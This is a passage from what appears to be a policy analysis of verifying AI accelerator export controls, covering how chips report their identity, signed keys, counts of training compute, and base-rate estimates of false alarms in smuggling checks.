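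C = n × P × u × t

where *n* is the number of accelerators, *P* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed they achieved and *t* the time in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 3,000 Ironwood chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The total is

3,000 × 2.307 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁴

This is below the EU threshold. But Google's software lists each Ironwood chip as two devices. An auditor who took *n* from the device list and *P* from the chip's specification would get 1.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold. The opposite mistake, using the number of chips with the speed of one device, would halve the correct total. This could cause a false acceptance by placing a model below the threshold when it was above it.

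Signed keys would give a reliable value of *n* if each package had one key and the record linked that key to the right model. Measuring *u* and *t* would still require a trusted meter.

**Inference monitoring** checks which AI model a company runs for its users, or how much it runs. If the verifier repeats some of the work, a wrong GPU model in the record could make it apply the wrong limits on rounding differences and raise a false alarm. If it loosened those limits to allow for doubtful records, it might miss a real change to the AI model. A signed GPU model name would correct the record, but legitimate differences between software routines would remain.

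| Check | Likely error from inconsistent self-reports | Would signed keys prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | False alarm | Yes, if the record uses device identity keys |
| Training-compute total | Miscount, which could wrongly place a model above or below a threshold | Partly: they establish how many chips there are, but not how much work each did |
| Inference monitoring | False alarm, or false acceptance if the verifier loosens its limits | Partly: they establish the type of GPU, but not the software routine |

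### Honest variation and deliberate misreporting

The cases so far involve honest owners whose hardware or software reports its identity in more than one way. Making these reports more uniform would reduce false alarms, but would not stop a dishonest owner from sending a false report. Signed keys help with both false alarms and deliberate misreporting.

A person with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, so Tee and Happel propose recognising GPUs by a hardware fingerprint instead in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Fingerprinting would make a stolen key less useful, but, as with maps of memory delays, officials would have to know how much a genuine chip's fingerprint changes over time. Requiring both a key and a fingerprint would make impersonation harder but false alarms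 more common, because genuine hardware could fail either test.

A larger difficulty is that each allowance for honest variation leaves less evidence against deliberate misreporting. If officials learn that a certain driver update changes device identifiers, they will be tempted to ignore every mismatch on machines with that driver. A dishonest owner could then blame a real substitution on the update.

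### How many alarms would be real

Even a small rate of honest mismatches can swamp a search for something rare. The following figures are invented. Suppose a registry covers one million chips, of which 100 have been diverted, and the check detects 95% of those. Suppose also that 0.1% of the honest chips fail the check for innocent reasons. Then

real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

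share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

So more than 91% of the alarms would be for chips with honest owners, even though 99.9% of such chips passed. An inspector would have to investigate 11 or 12 alarms, on average, to find one diverted chip.

Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Diverted chips | Detection rate | Honest mismatches | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
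|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

A more sensitive test hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. Cutting honest mismatches by a factor of ten makes about half the alarms real, so accurate records and stable identifiers could help inspectors more than better detection.

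The last row shows how much the proportion of false alarms depends on the amount of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If a similar share of newly exported chips were smuggled, most alarms would be real and the false ones would be tolerable. But chips that left before the Act took effect might never enter the registry. An effective check would also discourage smuggling, so the proportion of false alarms would rise over time.

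The example also treats mismatches as independent, but real ones would not be, because one software update could affect every accelerator in a data centre on the same day. This makes some accidental mismatches easy to recognise. If a thousand chips change their identifiers within an hour of an update, the update is the obvious explanation. However, a cluster of mismatches does not prove that the cause was accidental, because smuggled chips also move in groups. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

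### Exceptions and inspections

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a mistake would do. Under the August 2025 draft, a mismatch would lead at most to a report and an investigation, and the chip would keep working. The draft does not define the "credible information" that an exporter must report. If any failed check counted, BIS would receive about 1,000 mistaken reports in the first example. If exporters could dismiss any failure that had an innocent explanation, some of the 95 real cases would never reach an inspector.

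Foster intends to propose something much stricter in 2027. His bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a check of that licence before the GPU could connect. This would come closest to repeating the Alder Lake failures, because a false alarm could stop a customer from using hardware they had bought legally. Large training runs would be especially exposed. If each of 10,000 GPUs had an independent 0.1% chance of an honest mismatch, the chance of at least one failure would be

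1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

About ten GPUs would fail on average. Clustered mismatches would interrupt fewer runs but disable more GPUs at a time. An operating licence would therefore need a grace period, a quick appeal or spare capacity. These matter less when an alarm only starts an inquiry.

Before each inspection, BIS could run a cheaper check by asking the owner for fresh signed evidence and comparing it with repair records and recent software changes. Suppose this cleared 90% of the false alarms in the first example and wrongly cleared 5% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain, so inspectors would find a diverted chip in nearly half of their inspections. The extra check would miss five diverted chips, in addition to the five that the original check missed.

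Exceptions would do less damage if each covered a single documented cause, such as a change between two named driver versions, and expired once owners had updated their records. The owner should also have to supply a second form of identity. After AMD's change to its UUIDs, for example, a package's unchanged serial number would support the innocent explanation. An unsigned serial number is still a self-report, so for a chip without a signed key, an inspector might have to read the label on the part.

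Inspectors would also need to visit some sites that had raised no alarm. Otherwise, BIS would never learn how many diverted chips were passing the check, and could mistake a fall in alarms for a fall in smuggling. Surprise visits to a random sample would let inspectors estimate the rates of both missed diversions and honest mismatches, because they could compare the keys, serial numbers and physical parts of honest machines too. The sample would have to be large to find missed diversions if they were as rare as in the first example, where five of the million chips are diverted and pass unnoticed. A sample of 10,000 chips would probably include none of those five, but it would include about ten honest mismatches, enough for a rough first estimate of how often the records are wrong.
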